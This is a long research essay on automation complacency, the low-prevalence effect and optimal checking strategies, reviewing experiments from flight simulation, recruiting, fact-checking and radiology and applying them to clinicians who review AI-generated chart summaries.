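Twenty-four adults operated a simple flight simulation on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of one window and pumped fuel between tanks in another. A third window showed four engine gauges that the computer monitored. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge drifted from its normal position. Usually the computer detected this, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer failed to detect the fault, the light stayed green and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key.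 If the participant didn't react within ten seconds, the fault disappeared with no sign that it had occurred.

For half the participants, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56%). For the other half, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the other two tasks because the computer would monitor the gauges, but warned them that it was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

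Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught 82%. The gap appeared within about 20 minutes. Both groups faced an average of 4.5 failures per ten-minute block, so the constant-reliability group missed about 3 per block and the variable-reliability group fewer than 1. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without telling the participants. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

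Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's proposal that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device continues to behave the same way. A device whose performance visibly changes gives them a reason to keep monitoring it.

In a second experiment, participants who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the computer's reliability. Complacency in this simulation therefore depended on other work competing for attention. The people who missed two thirds of the failures had also been told to attend mainly to that other work, so their behaviour looks more like following instructions than carelessness. Hospitals give clinicians similar instructions when they introduce summaries to save time but also require clinicians to check every one.

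### Whether higher reliability lowers detection

In the 1993 experiment, participants whose computer caught 87.5% of faults and those whose computer caught 56% did not differ significantly in how many failures they noticed, which Parasuraman and colleagues called somewhat surprising. Detection was lower when the computer's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Writers on AI often cite the experiment as evidence that people monitor better machines less well, but it did not show that.

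The comparison was a weak test because it involved only about six people at each level. But even if a larger experiment had found a difference, users of the more reliable computer would still have missed fewer faults. That computer failed twice in each block, so they could miss at most two. The less reliable computer failed seven times, and if its users caught a third of these failures, they missed between four and five.

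Other experiments come closer to the claim. In a 1993 conference paper, May, Molloy and Parasuraman reported that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even with the least reliable automation they detected fewer than people who monitored manually. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training, then had them monitor automation at one of three reliability settings. Constant high reliability produced more complacency. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) also found poor detection with highly reliable automation, particularly when operators had no explanation of how it behaved. For a chart summary, such an explanation might be that the tool reads only the most recent notes, which would tell a doctor where to look for omissions.

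Most of these systems failed far more often than a cockpit instrument would. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) instead had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Most participants noticed the failure when monitoring was their only task, but only about half did when they also had to fly and manage fuel. They were less likely to notice it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, which suggests that a vigilance decrement can add to complacency. Because the experiment did not compare more and less reliable automation, it can't by itself support the claim that reliability lowers detection.

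*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) provides the most direct support. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As the system's reliability increased, participants trusted it more and monitored it less well, and at realistic levels of reliability their monitoring was severely impaired. Monitoring also got worse as participants gained experience with the system, and was poorest on the most mentally demanding displays. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people noticed a single failure over three sessions.

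May, Singh, Bagheri and Bailey, with their respective colleagues, found that participants caught a smaller share of a machine's failures when the machine was more reliable. The argument about AI summaries depends on this finding, and the 1993 study that found no effect is too small to outweigh it. The cause remains unclear, however, because failures are also rarer when a machine is more reliable. Participants may have relaxed because they trusted the machine, or they may have missed the failures because they were rare, as they would have without any machine. These findings also don't establish whether the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

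*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, pooled 18 experiments on how much of a task is automated. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the system functioned, but they coped worse when it failed. This harm was most likely when the system recommended or chose actions rather than only analysing information. A draft that proposes a treatment plan is therefore riskier in this respect than a summary that reports a patient's potassium results. Because the meta-analysis compares degrees of automation, it cannot show what happens when the same summary tool becomes more accurate.

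### Experts, eye movements and trust

Much of this work used students or other volunteers with no flying experience, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals and which training and instructions did not prevent. A hospital that relies on a reminder to "check carefully" is therefore using a measure that has worked poorly in laboratory studies.

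Where people look explains some of the automation failures they miss. In a 2005 study by Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic controllers used a tool that warned them when two aircraft were on course to come too close. When the tool failed to warn them of one such conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less often than they did without the tool. But the position of a display does not explain every miss. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen in a 1997 experiment, and people still missed failures.

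People can also look at the right information and not take it in. Manzey and colleagues had participants run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid made a wrong diagnosis, some accepted it even though they had called up the readings that contradicted it. Similarly, a hospital would be wrong to treat a click on a source link as proof that a doctor checked the summary. The click shows only that she opened the note, and she may have read it expecting to find what the summary had already told her.

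*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared participants who did a simulated flight task with and without an aid that prompted them when something needed their attention. When the aid gave no prompt, participants who had it responded correctly to 59% of events, compared with 97% of the same events for those without it. Those with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. Psychologists call the missed events "omission errors", meaning that the person failed to do something. An omission in a chart summary is a missing fact, but it can lead to an omission error. If a summary leaves out that a patient is being assessed for a kidney transplant, a doctor who relies on it has no prompt to ask about the transplant. Radiologists who read mammograms with computer-generated marks face a similar risk when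 the software leaves a tumour unmarked.

A survey of clinicians' trust is a poor substitute for measuring how many errors they catch. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, the dissertation behind the 2007 paper, found that operators who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation monitored less well. Other experiments have found only a weak link between reported trust and the number of failures people catch. MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organization, describes a questionnaire that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed to measure a person's potential for complacency. Such scores record attitudes, which are only one influence on checking. A doctor who distrusts a summary may have no time to open the chart, and one who trusts it may check anyway because she has to sign it.

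### The objection that complacency is only a label

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that specialists have adopted as if it were scientific. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were not developed for.

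The charge of circular evidence is easiest to see in accident investigation, where an investigator may attribute a missed warning to complacency and then cite the missed warning as proof that the crew was complacent. MITRE's review describes a writer who attributed the 1992 crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg to pilots relying too much on automation. A leading and much more specific explanation is that the crew probably entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that read the number as 3,300 feet per minute. That explanation attributes the crash to a confusing display, which engineers can change, rather than to the pilots' state of mind.

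Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008. They argued that a large body of experiments supports concepts of this kind, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and that evidence can refute claims about them. They also insisted that the concepts are distinct from performance. Their reply defended situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust, but did not defend complacency by name. Complacency is harder to defend as distinct from performance because the 1993 experiment measured it by the number of failures that people missed, and if complacency means missing failures, it can't also explain why people miss them.

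Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is convincing when someone uses "complacency" to explain a single error after the fact, but it has less force against the experiments. Participants using automation of constant reliability differed by 49 percentage points from those using automation of varying reliability, and that result stands whatever it is called. Eye-movement studies also measure monitoring independently of whether the person caught the failure. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. This is practical advice for chart summaries, since record systems log which notes a clinician opened and for how long. A hospital can use those logs to test, and possibly refute, a claim that doctors opened fewer source notes after an upgrade.

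Hollnagel and Dekker have since widened their objection. In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), they argue that the whole field treats people as unreliable components and tries to reduce the variation in what they do. In their view, systems work largely because people vary what they do to fill the gaps between work as designers imagine it and work as it is done. They cite a study of heart surgery teams with a new patient monitor. Before each operation, technicians had to relabel channels and rearrange windows so that the anaesthetists could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the monitor showed it only after they set it up.

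Official guidance on AI text is written for clinicians who compare a draft with its sources before signing. In practice, clinicians probably catch many errors less systematically, such as when a rheumatologist remembers that she stopped a patient's tacrolimus. Hollnagel and Dekker would expect a rigid checking procedure to miss errors that such knowledge catches. This warning about procedures is reasonable, but a doctor who has never met the patient doesn't have that knowledge.

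### How far the experiments apply to charts

A clinician reading a chart summary is more like the participants with three tasks than the people who watched Mackworth's clock. She reads between patients, with orders to enter and messages to answer, and the summary is meant to reduce the time she spends on the record. Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency when participants had competing work, so their findings apply fairly well to her. The findings on fatigue from long watching apply poorly, except to doctors who clear a backlog of drafts in one sitting.

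It is harder to judge whether a summary tool's reliability is constant. The tool may be accurate for a patient with a short record and unreliable for one with 20 years of notes. That variation could keep doctors alert, as it did the participants in 1993, but those participants could see the gauges drift. Summaries of simple and complex charts look equally fluent, so a doctor may not notice that the tool's reliability varies.

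Failure rates also differ. In the tests of GPT-4 on emergency notes, two thirds of the summaries contained at least one error, whereas Molloy and Parasuraman studied a single failure in half an hour. Someone who checked such summaries against the notes would keep finding errors and have little reason to relax. Research on highly reliable automation applies better to the false statements of newer tools than to their omissions, although a doctor who overlooks the omissions may relax as much as if there were none.

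A doctor who is responsible for a patient may try harder than volunteers did in a simulator, where they could not hurt anyone. But the volunteers could check a gauge at a glance, while a doctor may need several minutes to find the note that explains why a colleague stopped a drug. Other work is more likely to displace checking that takes this long.

In the 1993 study, people caught nearly every automation failure when they had only one task. That result may not carry over to reviewing AI summaries, because the participants had everything they needed on the gauges in front of them. The doctor at the quiet desk also had no competing tasks, but he missed the apixaban because the evidence was in a note he had not opened.

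## When checking less is a reasonable response to a better tool

A doctor could check any line of an AI summary against the chart, but checking every line of every summary would leave little time for patients. Even a doctor who divides her time as well as anyone could will miss some errors, so a missed error is weak evidence that she checked too little.

In 2000, the psychologist Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to research on complacency, arguing that nobody can show an operator to be complacent without first specifying how an optimal observer would behave. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto took up the argument in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), a chapter of IFIP's *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*. They wrote that complacency implies looking too seldom, and that missing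 a signal does not prove it, because someone watching several displays will miss signals even with the best possible strategy.

In a 2003 paper, Moray called operators complacent if they look less often than the optimal observer and sceptical if they look more often. He called monitoring that matches the optimum "eutactic". On this view, a doctor can also check too much, which takes time away from other patients. A NASA definition that complacency researchers often use is consistent with this view. It describes a lack of vigilance based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", which would not cover a doctor with good reason to trust a summary.

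Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

### What it costs to catch an error

A simple rule gives the optimum for a single summary. A check is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the summary contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, *H* is the harm that a correction averts and *C* is the cost of the check.

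Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and finds 60% of errors. At an error rate of 5%, 100 checks take 300 minutes and find three errors, which is 100 minutes per error found. At an error rate of 0.5%, finding three errors takes 1,000 checks, which is 1,000 minutes per error found. In British general practice, that is an increase from the time needed for 10 appointments to the time needed for 100.

If the average error does less harm than the loss of 100 appointments, a doctor who stops checking the better tool is right to do so. She goes from catching 60% of errors to catching none, but the number of errors left uncorrected still falls from 20 per 1,000 summaries to 5. Checking those 1,000 summaries would take 50 hours and catch three of the five errors.

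The conclusion depends heavily on *H*. Most errors in AI summaries do little harm, but a few could kill a patient. If one error in 50 is serious, at the lower error rate a doctor spends 50,000 minutes, or about five months of full-time work, checking summaries for each serious error she catches. A hospital might still consider that time justified if it saves a life, but it could probably save more lives by using the time differently.

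As a tool improves, a doctor can reasonably narrow her check well before she can reasonably stop checking. Suppose that 0.3% of the new tool's summaries contain a drug error, and that comparing the medicines in a summary with the current prescriptions takes half a minute and catches 90% of these errors. Catching one drug error would then take about 185 minutes of checking, far less than the 1,000 minutes for an average error. Drug errors are also more dangerous than most.

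### An optimal observer in the flight simulator

Under this rule, the right amount of checking falls as a tool improves. Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the best amount of checking for the flight simulator used in the 1993 complacency experiment and found that it hardly changed with the computer's reliability.

Bagheri and Jamieson had repeated that experiment, with the same constant and alternating levels of reliability, and recorded 24 participants' eye movements over twelve ten-minute blocks. Participants whose computer's reliability stayed at 87.5% looked at the gauges least and caught the smallest share of its failures. The researchers needed a benchmark to judge whether these participants looked too seldom.

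Their model has three windows, one each for the gauges, the tracking task and the fuel tanks. They assumed that each look lasts one second, so a participant can make at most one look per second across the three windows. Each window has a cost that falls from 1 if she never looks at it to 0 if she looks at nothing else. For the gauges, the cost is the share of the computer's failures that she misses. For the other two tasks, it is the share of the time that the aircraft or the fuel is outside its limits. To estimate how quickly each cost falls as looks become more frequent, they had volunteers look at one window in time with a metronome. The optimal strategy minimizes the sum of the three costs.

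The optimal strategy at both levels of reliability was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the tracking window every 1.5 seconds and the fuel tanks every 8.5 seconds. Participants with the constantly reliable computer monitored the gauges significantly less well than this optimum, while those whose computer alternated between the two levels did not differ significantly from it. This is evidence against Moray's defence, since the people who relaxed did worse than the optimum.

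The optimum ignores reliability, however, because the model penalizes the share of failures missed, not the number. The reliable computer failed twice in each block and the unreliable one seven times. Missing half of the failures carries a penalty of 0.5 in both cases, although it means one missed failure with the first computer and three or four with the second. If the model had counted missed failures, watching the gauges would have been worth 3.5 times as much with the unreliable computer, and the optimal observer would have watched the reliable one less. The model and the cost-of-checking rule therefore disagree because the model uses the catch rate and the rule uses the number of residual errors. A hospital that wants clinicians to catch a fixed share of errors must ask for the same effort however good the tool becomes, but one that wants to prevent the most harm with the hours it has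 should let them check less as the tool improves.

Participants with the constantly reliable computer monitored the gauges worse over the first three blocks, then improved, and by the eighth block did about as well as the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency, which should increase the longer people use a reliable machine. But the group's detection rate stayed low even as its monitoring recovered. The benchmark was also impossible to meet, because it assumes that people never look away from the screen, and participants had to look at the keyboard.

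### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A worker who sensibly checks less may still produce worse results. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua built a model in which this happens and then tested it on recruiters.

In the model, a worker decides whether a job candidate is good enough. She uses a signal from an AI to calculate the probability that the candidate is good. She can then accept the more likely answer, or investigate at a cost *C* and learn the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, so she investigates only if the chance that the more likely answer is wrong is greater than *C*. A more precise AI leaves her in doubt less often, so she investigates fewer candidates. If the AI is useless, she investigates everyone, and if it is perfect, she doesn't need to investigate anyone, so she makes no mistakes in either case. If the AI is somewhere between useless and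 perfect, some of the answers she accepts are wrong.

The table applies Dell’Acqua's equations to an invented case in which half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.1.

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates investigated | Wrong decisions | Accuracy minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 0.91 |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% | 0.94 |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.98 |

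When the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 87.5% in the model, the worker makes over 50% more mistakes, but she is better off by her own measure because she does half the work. A better tool can therefore lead to more errors, as people who worry about complacency fear, while reducing her effort can still be the worker's best choice. In the model, a worker who underrates the AI also makes fewer mistakes, because she investigates more and her investigations never mislead her.

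Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to a near-perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, which were for practice, but not on the other 32, which counted towards a bonus of up to $20.

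These figures add his estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20.2 s | 30.2 s | 18.8 s |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy score (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |

Recruiters with the better AI spent 38% less time on each application than those with the worse one, a clear difference. The evidence that they judged less accurately is much weaker. They did 0.21 points worse on a ten-point score that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The two groups also did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to open sections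 of an application.

Recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the better AI did not make them lazier than they would have been alone. The group with the worse AI was the unusual one, working harder than any other.

The recruiters with the better AI were right about 74% of the time, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. More effort might not have helped them, because nothing in an application could show for certain how good the candidate was at mathematics. A doctor who doubts a summary can usually resolve the doubt by finding the right note, so she is less likely to overrule a correct statement. Extra effort is therefore more useful for the doctor than for the recruiter.

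Dell'Acqua registered his hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which makes the borderline result more credible. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check but reports consistent results with them included. He also writes that recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved, but their estimated advantage over recruiters without AI was almost the same in the first and second halves of the main task. The study is widely cited but remains a working paper. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, still cites it as a 2022 working paper and calls the findings "clear and striking". That description fits the results on time spent much better than those on accuracy.

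### Fact-checkers and a confident AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), an MIT-led study, tested many more people and found that lost effort had a weaker effect. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

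In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated its chance of being true at 50%. This roughly follows the cost-of-checking rule, since a check is worth least when an error is least likely.

The second stage compared several ways of combining people with the AI. Participants put in 9–11% less effort, measured by time and use of outside sources, when they saw the AI's probabilities. Their accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, so the AI's information more than made up for the lost effort. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the quality of participants' own information, apart from what the AI contributed, and found that the drop in effort hardly changed it overall. But where the AI was fairly sure that a statement was false, the chance that participants' own information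 would have led them to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

Participants still relied too little on the AI when it was confident. Whenever it gave a statement a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had accepted its answer. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide those statements and gave people only the uncertain ones, along with the AI's probabilities. It was 74.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. This may not hold for professionals, because an earlier study found that radiologists gave AI advice too little weight but did not overrate themselves.

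A 2026 revision of the paper estimates the effect of a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. If people behaved as they had with GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still give them 13.9% of the statements, but their work would raise overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In this task, human review adds less as the tool improves, and having people decide every case would make the results worse.

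The participants could safely save effort because the AI's stated confidence was accurate and they saw it for every statement. A chart summary usually has no confidence figures for its statements.

### Whether the excuse holds for clinicians

Moray's defence applies to a clinician only if her checking is close to optimal. To find the optimum, she would have to count harm to other people as well as her own time, and know how likely the summary in front of her is to be wrong.

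The recruiters and fact-checkers earned more if they were right, and mistakes had few other consequences for them. A clinician who skips a check saves her own time, while most of the harm from a missed error falls on the patient, so the amount of checking that is best for her could be too little for her patients. Suppose the worker's cost of 0.1 in Dell'Acqua's model reflects only her own interests, and counting the patient's interests doubles the value of a correct decision. She should then investigate whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.05. With the AI that is right 87.5% of the time, she would investigate 53% of cases instead of 41%, and the share of wrong decisions would fall from 1.6% to about 0.65%.

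Errors that mislead later readers add to the harm, and the doctor who signed the summary will probably not hear of them. But the minutes she spends checking might come from the next patient's appointment, so a hospital that counted only the harm from errors would demand too much checking.

Clinicians also know much less about their tools than the people in these experiments did. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was and gave them feedback on the practice applications. Agarwal and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every statement. A clinician who misses an error usually gets no correction. If she believes the error rate is 0.5% when it is really 5%, she will think that catching each error takes 1,000 minutes of checking when it takes 100. Her decision to stop checking then follows logically from a false belief, and it is complacency under the NASA definition.

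People easily come to believe that a practice is safe when nothing bad has come of it. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss involving railway workers near Doncaster in England. They had walked back from their work site once without incident while trains were running, and assumed they could safely do so again after lunch. A doctor who has signed hundreds of summaries without hearing a complaint has similar evidence, but she can infer little from it about how many errors she signed.

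The rule that weighs the time a check takes against the errors it finds leaves out what the check teaches the doctor about how often the tool is wrong. A check that finds nothing still helps her decide how closely to read the next summary. If she stops checking altogether, she loses her best chance of noticing that a software update has made the tool worse. Some checking can therefore be worthwhile even if the errors it finds do not justify the time.

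Aerossurance discusses a 2012 paper by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones, who would drop the word "complacency" and ask whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. The distinction is useful for hospitals because accurate error figures could change the behaviour of a doctor who thinks her tool is almost never wrong, but would do little to change that of a colleague who knows the error rate and skips the check because she has 20 patients waiting.

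Even an accurate error rate can mislead if it is an average. Suppose a tool makes errors in 0.5% of summaries overall, but in 0.1% of those for the nine in ten patients with short records and 4.1% of those for the one in ten with long records. With the three-minute check, catching one error takes 5,000 minutes among the short records and about 120 among the long ones. If a long record takes ten minutes to check, the second figure rises to about 400 minutes, still less than half the 1,000 that the overall rate implies. A doctor who relies on the average will check the short records too much and the long ones too little. A hospital could avoid this by sending only the riskier summaries for full review, provided it knows which ones they are.

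The average can also hide differences between kinds of error. A doctor who knows from experience that her tool's statements are nearly always true may reasonably stop verifying them, but that experience is not a reason to stop looking for omissions.

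## Why rare errors are missed more often

People who search for something miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. A doctor who distrusts her summary tool and has time to check it can therefore still miss a larger share of its errors once they become rare. The effect differs from automation complacency because it also appears in people who search without a machine to trust, and from the vigilance decrement because it depends on how rare targets are rather than how long someone has been watching. It occurs even when searchers can look at an image for as long as they like.

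Rarity may partly explain why people monitor more reliable machines less well. But it cannot explain why participants in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment missed more failures when the computer's reliability was constant than when it varied, because both groups faced the same number of failures on average.

### Tools in simulated luggage

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in displays that resembled airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Multiplying prevalence by the miss rate, as in the residual-error formula, gives the share of all displays in which they missed a tool.

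| Displays with a tool | Tools per 1,000 displays | Share missed | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The miss rate roughly quadrupled from the first row to the last, but tools became 50 times rarer, so the volunteers caught a smaller share of the tools without missing more per 1,000 displays. At 1% prevalence, only 10 of every 1,000 displays contained a tool. Missing all 10 would still have meant fewer misses than at 10% prevalence.

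As errors become much rarer, the number missed might stop falling. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed data from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The miss rate was about nine times as high for the rarest items, at 73% compared with 8%. At those rates, players would miss 0.8 items per 1,000 bags if an item appeared in exactly 1% of bags, and 1.1 if it appeared in 0.15%. If it appeared in only 0.05%, they would miss about 0.4.

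These figures concern how often players met particular kinds of illegal item, not how often they met any illegal item, so they cannot show what happens when a tool's errors become rarer overall. They suggest that a doctor could catch most of her tool's usual errors but often miss a kind she meets once a year.

### Why searchers miss rare targets

Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, give three possible reasons why people miss rare targets more often. People may stop searching too soon, demand more evidence before they report a target, or give the wrong response by mistake.

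People naturally stop searching early when the right answer is nearly always "nothing here". Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that prevalence affected how long people took to report that a target was absent, but not how long they took to report that one was present. Eye-tracking research in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also found that people searching luggage look at fewer objects in each bag as targets become rarer.

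Some people are less prone than others to stop searching too early. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of displays. Students who searched longer before giving up tended to be more accurate (a strong correlation of 0.79). But making people slow down may not be enough. When Wolfe and colleagues penalized hasty answers in another experiment, miss rates stayed fairly high. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects early stopping as the explanation for misses in displays that keep changing.

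A stricter standard of evidence is also reasonable up to a point. Suppose unusual doses are ten times as common in the wrong lines of a summary as in the correct ones. A line with an unusual dose would then have a 91% chance of being wrong if half of all lines were wrong, but only about a 9% chance if 1% were. A reviewer who has learned that errors are rare will let more unusual doses pass, and some of those will be wrong.

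There is strong evidence that people become much less willing to report a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that this willingness fell by about 1.8 standard deviations. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger drops in willingness, a sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

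The shift toward counting fewer borderline cases as targets was larger in experiments that told participants after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Clinicians seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the shift in clinicians. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline cases as targets. A doctor who finds few real errors might similarly start to "correct" harmless wording, and the number of edits she makes would then be a poor guide to how many errors she catches.

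The evidence for response mistakes is weaker. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among up to 18 objects. Tools appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of displays. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with correction key |
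|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Participants with the key at first missed 27% of the rarest tools, so they evidently noticed many of them just after pressing "absent". Fleck and Mitroff concluded that much of the low-prevalence effect comes from the habit of pressing "absent". However, Peltier and Becker report that later experiments, including one of their own, did not replicate the result, and that Mitroff has since published evidence of the effect.

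Habit is also less likely to matter in slow work. Participants answered in under three seconds on average, whereas Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A doctor who reads a summary for a minute has time to notice a slip, but one who clicks "sign" through a long queue may not. In ordinary review, a doctor is more likely to stop comparing the summary with the chart after a few correct lines, or to see an odd dose and assume there is a reason for it.

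### Cancers slipped into a hospital's screening work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether specialists show the effect in their normal work. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 with a visible cancer and 50 from women with no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Over nine months, they added the cases under fictitious names to an urban hospital's breast screening, slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience had agreed to take part. Each case went to only one of them, and no radiologist reported recognizing a test case.

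Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing they were in a study. Half of the cases now had cancer.

| | Normal screening (about 1% with cancer) | Study session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The study found a statistically significant difference in missed cancers but not in false alarms. Normal screening missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the study session, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Most of the missed cancers were therefore visible to a radiologist who expected to find cancers.

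The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. But a false alarm in the study session did not send a healthy woman for further tests, so readers had a reason to report more doubtful cases. That alone could produce fewer misses and more false alarms. The mammograms also carried marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) software, so the radiologists were not working unaided. A cleaner comparison would be hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer.

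People also miss targets more often when they are rare in other kinds of search. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), Wolfe cites studies of laboratory specialists reading cervical smears and of newly trained airport screeners. He also suggests that low prevalence may account for perhaps half of the cancers missed in breast screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) adds that drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare.

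At the miss rates that Evans and colleagues found, radiologists reading 1,000 mammograms would miss 60 of 500 cancers (12%) at 50% prevalence and 3 of 10 (30%) at 1%. The lower count is not reassuring, because a screening programme cannot control how many women have cancer, so any fall in its catch rate means more missed tumours. The number of errors in AI summaries, however, depends on the tool. If errors are rare because the model has improved, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, but there are also fewer to catch.

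In one experiment, experts missed the rarest targets least often. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013), ten radiologists and ten novices each viewed 2,000 lung scans. Forty per cent of the scans had a bulla, an air pocket that is usually harmless, 8% had a hazy nodule that can be early cancer, and 2% had an obvious cancer. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the bullae, 1.7% of the nodules and 1.5% of the cancers. The novices missed 6.7%, 8.7% and 11.5%, although those differences could be due to chance.

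Nakashima and colleagues suggest that knowing which lesions are serious helped the radiologists find them even when they were rare. If so, doctors might also stay alert to dangerous drug errors that are rare. But the task was easy because the lesions differed in colour and stood out from the background. Half of all scans contained a lesion, so the radiologists had not learned to expect normal scans. The cancer figure is also based on about six misses in 400 scans. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the studies they pooled.

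### When the remaining errors are harder to see

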